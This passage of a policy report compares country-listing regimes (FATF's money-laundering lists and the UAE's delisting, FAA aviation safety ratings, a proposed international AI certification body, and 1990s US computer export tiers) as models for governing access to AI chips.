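Scheduling the visit may have been the most important decision. David Lewis, FATF's former executive secretary, told Bloomberg that it would be "unheard of" for a country to reach that stage and stay on the list. If he is right, the visit almost never changes the outcome, even though it is supposed to catch countries that comply only for show. A government that wants to help a friendly country would then have to do so earlier, in the review group's private meetings.

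The reports rely on unnamed sources, and lobbying doesn't prove that the UAE's removal was undeserved. American policy was also less friendly than Politico's account suggests. While the United States was reportedly supporting the UAE inside FATF, it was also sanctioning UAE-based shipping companies for breaking the price cap on Russian oil.

The UAE's removal was not unusually fast either. FATF took three other jurisdictions off the list on the same day. Gibraltar had needed only 20 months, though it had far less to fix, and Barbados and Uganda had each needed four years.

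### What the critics could show

Transparency International, an anti-corruption group, had warned FATF that removing the UAE from its gray list would be "premature", according to Al Arabiya's *UAE expected to exit watchdog FATF's gray list amid reforms* (2024). The group gave its reasons in *Unfinished business*. In 2022 the UAE's financial intelligence unit produced only 200 intelligence reports and sent the police just 12 cases of laundering the proceeds of foreign crimes. Estate agents, accountants and other professionals outside finance filed 1,076 reports of suspicious activity that year, up from 366, but the number of property sales nearly doubled over the same period.

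Those figures are less damning than they look. Reports nearly tripled while sales doubled, so reporting improved relative to the market, though from a very low base. The figures also stop at the end of 2022, when the UAE had been on the list for ten months, whereas FATF was judging what the country had done by early 2024.

Transparency International has a better argument about secrecy. FATF credited the UAE with more prosecutions, but outsiders could not check this because the data were not public. Transparency International also sampled 100 politically exposed people (officials and others whose positions make corruption a particular risk) named in a 2018 leak of Dubai property records. At least 58 still held property there, and there was no sign that the authorities had looked into where the money came from.

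Three months after the removal, journalists published Dubai Unlocked, an investigation based on newer leaked records. It showed that alleged drug lords and people under sanctions owned property in the city. Two members of the European Parliament said the investigation supported criticism of FATF's decision, according to OCCRP's *Dubai Revelations Prompt Questions From EU Parliamentarians* (2024). A FATF spokesperson replied that being delisted "does not mean a country's system is flawless". Most of the records dated from 2020 and 2022, so they reveal little about whether the reforms worked.

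That reply is accurate and explains much of the dispute. FATF removes a country for completing its action plan, and the UAE could do that while remaining one of the most attractive places in the world for dirty money. *Researchers identify global hotspots for flows of 'dirty money'* (Allen, 2025) reports that University of Sussex researchers concluded illicit money was moving on a large scale from the UK to a "Dubai-Kong axis". The UAE was most likely removed because it carried out real reforms and its friends made sure FATF judged them generously.

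### The EU's lists, from 2019 to 2025

The European Union keeps its own list, so it did not have to follow FATF, but an earlier attempt to depart from FATF's lists had failed. In February 2019 the European Commission proposed a list of 23 countries and territories, 11 of which were not on FATF's lists. The additions included Saudi Arabia and four American territories, among them Puerto Rico. The US Treasury said the same day that it did not expect American banks to take the list into account, and King Salman of Saudi Arabia wrote to European leaders. In March all 28 member states rejected the list.

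The governments said the process was not transparent and did not respect the named countries' right to be heard. Their complaint had merit, since the Treasury said the Commission had told the territories only days in advance. But it is hard to believe that a list without Saudi Arabia and the American territories would have met unanimous opposition. Zerden notes that Morse treats the episode as evidence of how much FATF's expertise and legitimacy matter. In 2020 the Commission adopted a method that lets it rely largely on FATF's assessments.

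In March 2024, three weeks after FATF delisted the UAE, the European Commission proposed removing it from the EU's list too, in a package that also covered Barbados, Gibraltar, Panama and Uganda. The European Parliament rejected the package that April by 490 votes to 64, with 56 abstentions, according to its *Identifying high-risk third countries with strategic deficiencies* (2024).

The European Parliament's *Objection to a delegated act* (2024) calls the UAE's improvements "undeniable" but bases its objection on low numbers of investigations and prosecutions, gold from Sudan's war, and evidence that the UAE was helping Russia get round sanctions. FATF's standards require countries to enforce United Nations sanctions, and the UN has imposed none on Russia over Ukraine. Parliament was therefore faulting the UAE partly for something FATF does not assess, but it argued that EU law allowed it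 to consider the evasion of sanctions on Russia.

Parliament's treatment of Gibraltar is harder to defend. In the resolution, it complains that the EU and Britain had not yet concluded a post-Brexit treaty on the territory, which has nothing to do with how well Gibraltar's banks check customers. The law firm Mishcon de Reya says that Spanish members opposed the removal partly to gain leverage in that dispute. Barbados and Uganda fared worst. The resolution contains no criticism of either, but Parliament could only accept or reject the whole package, so both stayed on the EU list for more than a year longer.

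In January 2025 the UAE's economy minister told reporters, "I do not understand how the UAE is still on the black list," according to Bloomberg Law's *UAE Concerned EU’s Keeping It on Dirty-Money ‘Black List’* (2025). The EU and the UAE agreed to open trade talks on 10 April and launched them on 28 May, according to Middle East Briefing's *EU Removes UAE from High-Risk Money Laundering List*. The listing had been an obstacle in the talks, according to a Financial Times report relayed by EnterpriseAM. On 10 June the Commission again proposed to remove the UAE. This time Parliament let the change through when four motions to reject it failed on 9 July, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament does not reject update of list of high-risk countries*.

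Campaigners saw the UAE's delisting as a trade concession. According to Transparency International EU's *Appeal to object to the Commission’s Delegated Regulation* (2025), the Commission had found only "some progress" in cooperation with European police and courts, and the UAE had granted a single extradition request during its dialogue with the EU. The UAE had also offered commitments, including one to "explore the possibility" of sharing reports of suspicious cash. The group complained that the Commission was adding Algeria and Angola to the list despite similar promises. But both countries were on FATF's grey list at the time and the UAE was not, which weakens the comparison.

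The Commission had already proposed taking the UAE off the list a year before the trade talks began, so the talks can't explain why it wanted the delisting. They may help explain why Parliament stopped resisting, but the election of a new Parliament in June 2024 may also have played a part.

### Russia and Sudan

Russia's case suggests that FATF's procedures limit what its most powerful members can do. FATF made the openly political decision to suspend Russia's membership in February 2023, a year after the invasion of Ukraine. It had evaluated Russia fairly favourably in 2019, and an opinion piece in CounterPunch (2023) points out that the suspension was not based on any finding that Russia's controls were inadequate.

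Ukraine has repeatedly asked FATF to blacklist Russia. The United States and most of Europe had strong reasons to support this, but Russia was still on neither of FATF's lists after the October 2026 plenary. FATF lists countries by consensus, and its members include China and India, which have stayed on good terms with Moscow. It's therefore impossible to tell how much Russia was protected by its evaluation and how much by its relations with countries like these. The Commission, which doesn't need such a consensus, added Russia to the EU's list in December 2025.

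Sudan was on a list that one government controlled. The United States named it a state sponsor of terrorism in 1993, when Osama bin Laden was living there. Sudan expelled bin Laden in 1996, and American officials later praised its help against terrorist groups, but it stayed on the list. In 2019 the army removed Sudan's dictator, Omar al-Bashir, after months of protests. The new civilian prime minister, Abdalla Hamdok, made getting off the list a priority.

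US law allows a president to remove a country from the list of state sponsors of terrorism if it has not supported terrorism for six months and promises not to do so again. The Trump administration also wanted Sudan to pay $335 million for victims of past al-Qaeda attacks and to recognise Israel. Prime Minister Hamdok told the US secretary of state in August 2020 that a transitional government had no mandate to recognise Israel. On 23 October President Trump notified Congress that Sudan would come off the list, and announced the same day that Sudan and Israel had agreed to normalise relations. The removal took effect in December.

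The money at least had some connection with terrorism. Recognising Israel had none with the legal test, which Sudan had arguably met years before.

### Do allies get easier treatment?

Morse's evidence suggests that close ties to the United States do not keep a country off FATF's list. Zerden reports that at least 18 official US allies have been on it, along with several other economies close to the United States. Members who want to help a friendly country have to argue about narrow technical points and find others who agree, and one supporter is seldom enough. In 2020, according to RUSI, Turkey was reportedly the only member that supported removing Pakistan.

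But the United States has dozens of allies, so 18 listings don't rule out leniency. They also don't show how quickly allies are delisted. A good test would compare allies with other countries that had similar evaluation results, looking at how often FATF listed them and how long they stayed listed. Researchers have mostly studied how listing affects countries instead.

The closest thing to a statistical test concerns the evaluations that lead to listing. Littrell (2021), in *Biases in National AML Risk Assessments*, ranked 106 countries by their FATF ratings for laws and for effectiveness. The United States came 77th for its laws but fourth for effectiveness. The Cayman Islands came fourth for laws and 74th for effectiveness. Littrell, who worked at the central bank of the Bahamas, then tried to predict the effectiveness rank of 61 countries with white or black majorities:

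effectiveness rank = α + β₁ ln(GDP) + β₂ ln(GDP per head) + β₃ (former colony) + β₄ (small island) + β₅ (rank for laws) + β₆ (black majority) + ε

"Former colony" here means only the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It, small island and black majority are yes-or-no variables, and ε is whatever the equation can't explain. Countries with black majorities ranked 22 places lower than the rest of the equation would predict, and small islands 20 places lower; both results were statistically significant. When Littrell tested the ranking for laws in much the same way, having a black majority made no significant difference.

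Bias among assessors could explain this pattern, because they have much more room for judgment when they rate effectiveness. It could also be explained by these countries having weaker courts and police than their income suggests, which the equation does not measure. Littrell concedes that running so many variables on 61 countries could be called "data torture". The study doesn't test political alliances.

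Vixio's *Data Dive*, an analysis by a company that sells regulatory data, argues that FATF's listing choices poorly match FATF's own ratings. By Vixio's scoring, Kenya got two points out of 33 for effectiveness but was not on the grey list, while Jordan scored much higher and was on it. This may just reflect timing, since Kenya's evaluation dated only from September 2022 and countries get time to fix their problems before FATF names them. FATF grey-listed Kenya in February 2024, after Jordan had left the list.

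### What the next government learns

A government deciding whether to reform has to ask how much reform improves its chance of removal. Suppose that leaving the list is worth B to it, and that reform costs C. If the chance of removal is p with reform and q without it, reform is worthwhile when

(p − q) × B > C.

Suppose leaving a blacklist is worth $1 billion to a government and reform costs $500 million. If reform raises the chance of removal from 10% to 90%, it is worth $800 million, so the government should reform. If friendly governments could get the country removed half the time without reform, reform would add only 40 percentage points, worth $400 million, and the government would do better to lobby.

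If the critics are right about why the UAE was removed, its removal would raise q, the chance of being delisted without reform, but mainly for countries with similar influence. Uganda can't send ministers around the world promising a trade deal, so it would still have to make the reforms, and it would have one more reason to resent the process. The damage would be greatest among rich financial centres, which also handle far more of the world's dirty money than countries like Uganda.

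For years, Sudan could cooperate against terrorism and still stay on the US list of state sponsors of terrorism. Something similar can happen at FATF without anyone intending it. Syria and Yemen had completed their action plans on paper by June 2014, but FATF could not send a team to check because of the fighting, and both were still on the grey list in October 2026.

Suspicion that listings are political could also reduce B. Banks have less reason to act on a list if they think it mostly reflects which countries have political allies, and a listing would then cost every country less, including those that FATF treated fairly.

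A list run by many states is hard to manipulate because a few objections can keep a country on it. The same rule slows the process and can also keep a country off the list, as governments friendly to Russia may have done for it. A government that runs its own list can reward reform within weeks and set its own terms. But the listed country has to trust that no new conditions will be added and that the next president will keep the bargain. In January 2025, for example, President Biden moved to take Cuba off the terrorism list, and President Trump reversed the decision six days later.

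Publishing the criteria would only partly help. The terrorism law has criteria, but they allow a president to remove a country without requiring him to, so Sudan could meet them and still have no right to be removed. A chip tier would have the same weakness if Washington published standards without committing to promote countries that met them. Governments with something to offer would then have good reason to bargain instead, as the UAE has done for its American chips.

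## Aviation safety ratings, and a proposal to certify countries for AI

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rates countries on safety, so its ratings are a better guide than FATF's lists, which are about crime, to whether a list could spread safety rules for AI. Since 1992 the FAA has judged whether each country's aviation authority supervises airlines to the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation. Countries that pass are in Category 1, and those that fail are in Category 2. Airlines from a Category 2 country may keep their existing US flights but may not add new ones.

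### How the FAA rates a country

The FAA rates the regulator and not its airlines, according to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*. It assesses countries whose airlines fly or want to fly to the United States, or whose flights American airlines sell under their own flight numbers (codesharing). The FAA publishes its checklist, which covers eight "critical elements":

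- aviation law
- operating regulations
- a national authority that oversees safety
- qualified and trained staff
- technical guidance
- licensing and certification
- surveillance
- fixing safety problems

A country that falls short on any one of the eight goes into Category 2.

A small team, including inspectors and a lawyer, usually spends a week in the country and then writes a report. If the team has found failings, the FAA holds "final discussions", where the country can show what it has fixed since the visit. The FAA publishes a rating only after that. The law firm Pillsbury says that months or years of informal talks often come first, so a downgrade should rarely surprise anyone in the country's government.

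To return to Category 1, a country must request and pass a reassessment. In 2022 the FAA also promised every downgraded country a corrective action plan with a timetable, much like FATF's (Federal Register, 2022). The FAA suspended the policy in August 2024 after receiving questions about it, and invited public comments on a revised version in its *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2024).

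The United States can impose the penalty alone, because under the 1944 Chicago Convention a scheduled airline needs a country's permission to fly there. The ratings don't cover aviation security. A different US agency inspects foreign airports for security, so the US government already assesses the two separately in aviation.

### India, Mexico and Thailand

India had years of warning before the FAA downgraded its safety rating. In 2009 the FAA found India's regulator badly understaffed and threatened a downgrade. The cabinet committed to hiring more than 500 people, and India kept its rating, according to AviTrader's *FAA restores India’s Category 1 aviation safety rating* (2015). The regulator then had four heads in succession, and its work deteriorated. The FAA audited it in September 2013, returned in December to check whether the problems had been fixed, and downgraded India on 31 January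 2014, as a minister told parliament in Rajya Sabha's *Written Answers to Unstarred Questions* (2014). The downgrade prevented Air India and Jet Airways from expanding in the United States.

A reassessment that December still produced 12 findings. According to the Indian Ministry of Civil Aviation's *Monthly Summary for the Month of March, 2015* (2015), India had not finished hiring flight operations inspectors or training them on every type of aircraft its airlines flew, and the FAA also raised the inspection of foreign repair firms as an issue. India's regulator presented its fixes at the end of March 2015, and the FAA restored Category 1 in April, a little over 14 months after the downgrade.

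Kapil Kaul of the aviation consultancy CAPA doubted that much had changed. In Business Standard's *India's aviation safety rating upgraded by U.S. regulator* (2015), he argued that India's regulator needed a fundamental restructuring and a technical professional at its head. His doubt was reasonable, since India had already saved its rating once by promising more staff.

The FAA downgraded Mexico on 25 May 2021, after a reassessment from October 2020 to February 2021, according to its *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico’s Safety Assessment* (2021). The FAA never published the details of the failings, according to Travel Weekly's *FAA restores top safety rating for Mexico's civil aviation*. Airline Pilot Central's *Why Did FAA Downgrade Mexico’s Aviation-Safety Rating?* relays a Wall Street Journal report that Mexico's regulator had too little legal authority and that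 its staff were poorly trained and paid. President Andrés Manuel López Obrador replied that Mexico was following international norms.

FAA experts visited Mexico several times over the next two years to help, and the agency restored the country's Category 1 rating on 14 September 2023 (FAA, *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status*, 2023). Until then, Mexican airlines could not add US routes or flights, or put larger aircraft on existing routes. Holmes (2023), in *Mexico’s Airlines Safety Upgrade May Be The Lift Investors Have Been Waiting*, puts the industry's losses at more than $1 billion. Holmes is a fund manager who was recommending the sector to investors, so the figure is rough at best.

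Thailand took almost ten years to regain Category 1, the FAA's top safety rating. The FAA downgraded it in 2015 over a shortage of technical officers and problems with certifying airlines to carry hazardous goods, according to Reuters' *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating* (2025). When the FAA reassessed the country in November 2024, it found 36 things to correct, according to *Thailand Regains FAA Category 1 Status After Nearly a Decade* (2025), a statement from the Thai regulator, CAAT. Thailand dealt with them in time for final discussions in March 2025 and regained the rating in April.

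One likely reason for the delay is that Thailand had little to lose. No airline was flying between Thailand and the United States when the FAA restored the rating, according to ch-aviation's *US FAA reinstates Thailand's IASA Category 1* (2025). United Airlines returned to Bangkok that October after more than 11 years away, which the Thai regulator presented as a benefit of the new rating (CAAT, 2025). But United must have left before the downgrade, and Category 2 does not stop American airlines from flying to a country.

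The stakes can't be the whole explanation, because India recovered twice as fast as Mexico, whose airlines depend far more on American routes. Staff shortages may be quicker to fix than gaps in a regulator's legal powers, but the FAA found problems with the regulator's staff in all three countries. A parliament can pass an aviation law in a few weeks, but a regulator needs years to build a corps of inspectors and has to pay them enough that they don't leave for the airlines.

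### What a downgrade costs

Sarmidi, Khairuddin and Zainuddin (2021), in *The Economic Impacts of Air Safety Rating Downgrade for Malaysia*, tried to estimate the loss from Malaysia's downgrade in November 2019. They first used data from 18 countries between 1994 and 2018 to find out how downgrades affect passenger numbers:

ln(passengers) = α + β₁ ln(world GDP) + β₂ ln(prices) + β₃ ln(exchange rate) + β₄D + ε

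D is 1 while a country is downgraded and 0 otherwise, so β₄ measures the change in passengers associated with a downgrade. The three economists then put this estimate into a model of how Malaysian industries buy from one another, to trace the loss from airlines to their suppliers, shops and other businesses. They estimated a total loss of 722.5 million ringgit, or about 0.06% of Malaysia's GDP.

That is a small loss for a whole economy, and the estimate is shaky because only six countries in the data count as downgraded. The comparison group also includes Costa Rica, which the FAA downgraded in the 1990s.

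A downgrade can do much more harm if other governments act on it. The European Union bans unsafe foreign airlines, sometimes all the airlines of a country, and it banned Indonesia's airlines two months after the FAA downgraded the country in April 2007. Sarmidi and colleagues cite a study of the Philippines, which found that the FAA's downgrade had a minimal effect on aviation but the EU ban in 2010 significantly reduced tourism. The ban also seems to push governments to reform. In *Evaluations show EU aviation safety legislation on the right track* (2019), the European Commission calls it a strong incentive, though the Commission was evaluating its own policy.

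### Did the ratings make flying safer?

The FAA found deficiencies in two-thirds of the authorities it assessed when the programme began. By 2022, 90% of rated countries were in Category 1, which the agency described as "broad evidence of the program's effectiveness". An FAA official quoted in Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* credits the programme with helping more than 100 countries improve.

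These figures show that regulators improved, but not that the ratings were the reason. ICAO was also auditing the same authorities, and many of the countries were getting richer. The 90% figure also makes the record look better than it is, because since 2013 the FAA has removed countries from its list after four years without US flights, codeshares or much contact with the agency. A Category 2 country whose airlines stopped trying to enter the American market would eventually drop out of the count.

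Some evidence suggests that the standards themselves matter. Spence (2013), a Purdue University master's thesis, found that countries that complied with more of ICAO's standards had lower fatality rates in commercial aviation, regardless of their wealth or the size of their industry. This is only a correlation, and a government that runs good courts and hospitals probably runs a good aviation authority too. Even so, FATF has no comparable evidence that complying with its standards reduces money laundering.

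Nobody seems to have tested whether an FAA downgrade leads to fewer accidents. A test would be difficult because most countries go years without a fatal airline crash, and because a downgrade also brings extra FAA inspections of the airlines that still fly to the United States.

### Less politics, but not none

Latin American governments and airlines suspected the FAA's motives in the 1990s. Of the 34 countries that had failed at one point, 25 were in Latin America and the Caribbean, according to FlightGlobal. The FAA froze the US flights of Costa Rica's national airline just as American airlines were gaining unlimited access to Costa Rica. A downgrade holds back foreign airlines while their American competitors can keep adding flights, so the suspicion was natural even if the inspectors were fair.

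Still, the ratings have caused much less anger than FATF's lists. One reason is that the FAA applies ICAO's standards instead of its own, and almost every country has agreed to them. Small states could fairly complain that FATF had written rules for non-members, but a government that belongs to ICAO can't say that about aviation. The penalty also falls on only a few airlines, and nobody accuses the country of helping criminals.

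The ratings don't follow American alliances closely either. Thailand, a US treaty ally, spent nearly a decade in Category 2, while China was in Category 1 in April 2025, according to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025). That makes the ratings easier to defend than a chip tier that depends on how friendly a country is with the United States.

### A proposal to certify countries for AI

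*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a similar system for AI. An International AI Organization (IAIO) would certify countries, and governments would restrict trade with uncertified countries. The twelve co-authors, two of them at Microsoft, draw on aviation, FATF and shipping. In shipping, a UN agency audits countries, and ports can detain or turn away ships from countries that fall short.

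The IAIO might be an independent non-profit, because the most powerful states disagree too much about AI for a UN agency to work well. Its board could reserve some seats for the countries with the most advanced AI, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's board does for those most advanced in nuclear technology. National regulators would still supervise domestic companies, so the IAIO's inspectors would not need to see how the best models work.

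To get a certificate, a country would need laws that match the international standard and the ability to enforce them. The IAIO would probably judge results as well, much as FATF does with its eleven outcomes. In one version, each country would have to license:

- **Advanced models** trained with more than, for example, 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Developers would notify the regulator before training, and they or an outside party would evaluate the risks.
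- **AI companies** that train large models. They would have to show that their systems are secure and that they have followed the rules in the past.
- **Data centres** with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Operators would account for every chip, protect models from theft and refuse unlicensed customers.

The first and third thresholds are fairly consistent with each other. A thousand H100 chips can do at most about 2 × 494.7 trillion × 1,000, or roughly 10¹⁸, operations a second, so they would need about 12 days at full speed to reach 10²⁴. Chips rarely run at full speed, so in practice it would take several weeks. As training methods improve, the same number of operations produces a more capable model, so the IAIO would have to keep revising the 10²⁴ threshold.

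### The penalty and the reward

Trager and colleagues suggest that governments could ban imports of products whose supply chain includes any AI from an uncertified country. They also suggest that governments could refuse to export chips and other inputs to such countries.

A stronger version would require every certified country to write these restrictions into its own law. Normally, each government hopes that another will take on the burden of punishing a rule-breaker. Under this version, the punishment would be automatic, and a government would have to act to avoid imposing it. But if one of the biggest markets left, others might follow and the arrangement could collapse.

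States with advanced AI would join to stop competitors from undercutting their safety rules, and other states would join to keep access to chips and markets. Poorer countries could ask the IAIO to monitor companies on their behalf, so they wouldn't need to build their own technical agency. The proposal also calls for sharing safe AI technology with members.

A government could earn the certificate and still not get advanced chips. According to a footnote in the proposal, a certificate would probably be necessary for buying them but not sufficient, because export controls also depend on other things. The reward for a good FAA rating is more certain, since the US government approves the pending applications of a country's airlines once the country is in Category 1.

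If certification did guarantee access, the incentive could be stronger than in aviation. A freeze on new routes hurts slowly because air travel grows slowly. Demand for compute has been growing much faster, so a country limited to last year's chips would soon be short of compute.

### No agreed standard for AI safety

FAA inspectors can check a country against standards that ICAO has developed since the 1940s. These include rules on pilots' licences, how airlines operate and whether aircraft are fit to fly, and draw on decades of testing and crash investigations. AI has no equivalent standards, and researchers are still developing tests for dangerous abilities. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that a model's abilities can be hard to predict. They propose certification only once countries agree on the risks and minimum standards.

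Their main reply is that countries could begin with what they already agree on. A test of whether a model gives instructions for terrorism, for example, may not require anyone to reveal trade secrets. The standards could also set goals and leave each country to choose its own methods. In related work on certifying AI systems and organisations, *AI Certification*, Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett (2021) suggest emphasising lasting criteria, such as ethics training for developers, and updating the technical ones as AI changes.

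Most of the FAA's eight elements would carry over to AI quite easily. Inspectors could check today whether a country has an AI law, a licensing system, and a regulator with trained staff and the power to act on what it finds. Technical guidance would be harder to carry over. Aviation inspectors know what a cracked wing looks like and what to do about it, but there is no agreed list of faults for AI inspectors to look for, or of test results that should stop a release.

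A country could therefore earn a certificate and still approve dangerous models in good faith. Cihon and colleagues warn of two common failures in certification. Organisations may display the symbol without changing what they do, or they may comply fully with a programme that doesn't achieve its aim. Better inspections can catch the first failure, the ceremonial compliance familiar from FATF, but can't fix the second, which comes from a flaw in the standard.

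The evidence Trager and colleagues cite for the model is inconclusive. They note that airline accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had multiplied thousands of times. But aircraft also became far more reliable over those 75 years. They also cite the growing share of countries whose laws FATF rates as satisfactory, but results lagged far behind those laws.

### Verification and poorer countries

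Even with a good standard, violations could be hard to detect. An aircraft has a registration number and has to land somewhere, but an AI model can be copied, and a company could use one from an uncertified country to design a product without leaving any trace in the product. Trager and colleagues admit that software is harder to control than physical goods. Chips are easier to track, and their paper suggests a registry of who owns each one. The export restrictions therefore look more practical than the import ban.

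The IAIO might also need secret information to set its standards. If a company found a way to train models with a tenth of the usual compute, the IAIO would need to know so it could lower its threshold, but the company's government would not want rivals to find out. The proposal cites the International Atomic Energy Agency, which persuaded governments to share intelligence by letting very few staff see it and punishing leaks. The twelve researchers expect such precautions to help only in some cases.

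A country with few officials and no AI industry could lose access to chips because it can't afford a regulator. This problem is familiar from FATF's grey list, which filled up with countries that had few resources. Monitoring by the IAIO would reduce the cost, and aviation gives some reason to hope that countries would also get outside help. After ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train its staff. But the home country would still have to punish violations itself, which requires a working court that outside monitors can't supply.

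The IAIO could also copy the FAA's practice of rating only countries whose airlines serve or want to serve the American market. A country with no large data centre would not need a certificate until somebody wanted to build one there, and until then it would not appear on a public list of failures.

### Since 2023

No international body certifies countries for AI. The idea has persisted mainly in research. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), which cites Trager and colleagues, recommends a conditional AI safety treaty. The American chip rules of 2025 attached conditions to access, but mostly to keep chips and models secure.

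More countries now have AI rules that a certifier could examine. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) catalogues the rules of twenty jurisdictions outside the leading AI powers. It excludes voluntary industry commitments because companies have no mandate to govern, and a certifier would presumably exclude them too.

It also leaves out defence and national security. Many AI laws exempt these uses, and governments often don't publish any rules that apply instead, so outsiders can't tell whether such rules exist. Trager and colleagues also limit their proposal to civilian AI, partly because they expect arms control to take much longer. A certified country could license every commercial data centre and still train military models on the same kind of chips with no outside check.

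## The US computer export tiers of the 1990s

The United States first sorted all countries into tiers for access to computing power in the 1990s. The main worry then was nuclear weapons, because designers can use fast computers to simulate explosions they would otherwise have to test. President Clinton announced four tiers in 1995, and they took effect in January 1996. According to the White House's *Export Controls on High Performance Computers* (2001), one aim was "limiting the acquisition of computational capabilities by potential adversaries". Officials wanted to match the controls to the risk in each country and did not design the tiers as an incentive to reform.

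### Who was in each tier

The limits were in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. A good desktop computer of 1998 scored about 400. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, sets out the original terms:

- **Tier 1 (28 countries):** Western Europe, Canada, Japan, Mexico, Australia and New Zealand. Exporters needed no licence for any computer.
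- **Tier 2 (106 countries):** Latin America, South Korea, South Africa, most of Southeast Asia, Poland, Hungary and others. Exporters needed a licence above 10,000 MTOPS.
- **Tier 3 (50 countries):** China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia, Vietnam, the Arab countries outside tier 4, the other former Soviet republics and the rest of Eastern Europe. Exporters needed a licence above 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and above 7,000 for civilian ones.
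- **Tier 4 (7 countries):** Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria. These faced a virtual embargo.

Officials assigned countries to tiers by six criteria: weapons programmes, membership of non-proliferation agreements, the quality of export controls, relations with the United States, UN sanctions and past licensing. A government could improve its export controls, but it had much less influence over how US officials saw it.

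Tier 3 status did little to restrict civilian buyers. About 85% of the high-performance computers that American companies exported between January 1996 and September 1997 were rated between 2,000 and 5,000 MTOPS, so a university in Cairo could have bought most of them without a licence.

### What Congress added in 1997

Exporters had to decide for themselves whether a buyer was civilian, and some got it badly wrong. Seventeen American computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid an $8.5 million fine.

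Congress responded in November 1997 with a law, which the Wisconsin Project's *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers* explains and reprints. Before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to tier 3, an exporter had to notify the Commerce Department, which had 24 hours to tell the Defense, Energy and State departments and the arms control agency. If any of them objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. The Commerce Department also had to check each of these computers after delivery.

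Inspectors making these checks could confirm that a computer was where it should be, but government laboratory officials told GAO that it was easy to hide what the computer was doing. China refused all checks until June 1998, when it reportedly agreed to them.

The law also restricted which countries could leave tier 3. The president could not remove China or Russia, because they were recognised nuclear-weapon states outside NATO. He could remove India, Israel or Pakistan only if they signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which for India would have meant giving up nuclear weapons. This condition applied to Israel despite its friendship with the United States.

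### Limits that doubled every 15 months

William Reinsch, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, predicted that the "absurdity" of the 2,000 MTOPS level would soon become obvious. The limit for civilian buyers in tier 3 had to rise quickly:

| Announced | Limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| Original terms, in force January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
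| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| December 2001 | 190,000 |

The last figure is the level for notifying the government, which by then equalled the licence limit. The limit rose 27-fold in just under six years, doubling about every 15 months.

The law made it hard to keep up, because any new notice level had to wait 180 days while Congress considered it. Clinton reported a new level of 28,000 in August 2000, and it took effect on 26 February 2001. By then Congress had cut the wait to 60 days, so the next level, 85,000, replaced it 22 days later, on 20 March, according to the Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS) in *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001).

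Officials mostly set the limits just above the performance of computers that were about to become common. For example, they chose 28,000 because they expected eight-processor computers, rated at 26,000, to be widely available by early 2001.

GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the whole system ineffective. The controls covered individual machines, but a buyer could link many small computers into a cluster. Engineers had already built clusters of up to 70,000 MTOPS from parts anyone could buy, when the limit was 28,000. GAO printed a photograph of a cluster at a research centre in India. Officials at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, pointed out that a cluster was harder to run than to build, so it wasn't a perfect substitute for a supercomputer.

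GAO also reported that government and industry experts considered MTOPS outdated. The score depended mostly on the processor's clock speed. It left out how quickly the machine fetched data from memory and how well its parts were connected, and it could be wrong by a factor of two.

GAO had been more hopeful about the controls in 1998. It found that American companies and their subsidiaries dominated the market, that only three Japanese companies competed with them worldwide, and that tier 3 countries could not easily get unrestricted access to computers above 2,000 MTOPS elsewhere. It criticised the government for relaxing the limits without evidence that such machines were uncontrollable. The two findings can both be right, because only a few companies made the big machines, while the parts for a cluster were widely sold.

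In January 2001 the Clinton administration concluded that there were "no meaningful or effective control measures" for computer hardware, according to IT World Canada's *U.S. government throws in towel on computer export limits*. The administration still kept tier 3, as the law required.

The government dropped MTOPS in 2006. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) describes the replacement, which counts only calculations on 64-bit numbers. The formula multiplies the number of calculations per second by 0.9 for vector machines, the specialised supercomputers that worried officials most, and by 0.3 for other machines. The new limit was a weighted 0.75 trillion, so a non-vector machine could perform up to 2.5 trillion calculations a second.

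The bureau stopped counting arithmetic on short numbers because counting it inflated the scores of cheap processors that were less useful for weapons research. AI training mainly uses this arithmetic, so the current chip measure, TPP, counts it again. Like MTOPS, TPP leaves out memory.

### India's Cray and the PARAM

India's dispute with Washington over supercomputers began a decade before the tiers. In the mid-1980s, India asked for an American supercomputer, mainly to forecast the monsoon. American officials feared that scientists would use it to design nuclear weapons. They wanted Americans to operate the computer and make surprise inspections, which India rejected as an infringement of its sovereignty, The Christian Science Monitor reported in December 1986.

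The United States refused to sell India the Cray model it wanted but sold it a less powerful one for weather forecasting. Down To Earth's *Fray over Cray* says the machine was under direct American security until 1994. The security seems to have been effective. According to Geospatial World, a gatekeeper appointed by the United States monitored who came in and what they ran, so India's space agency could not use the machine. The agency was waiting 12 to 18 hours for each radar image from its aircraft to be processed, so it began to look at Indian computers.

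A second sale failed completely. Around 1990, Cray built a $10 million supercomputer for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, but the two governments argued over safeguards for two years, and India gave up in December 1992. *Delayed delivery obsoleted SN1205 before delivery* (2021) reprints a Washington Post report that the machine was still on the factory floor in Wisconsin, where Cray was using it to test spare parts.

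In 1988 the Indian government set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) to build its own computers. Its first, the PARAM 8000, appeared in 1991 and could do about a billion calculations a second, according to My Science School. By the time of Down To Earth's article, C-DAC had sold 30 PARAM machines, four of them abroad.

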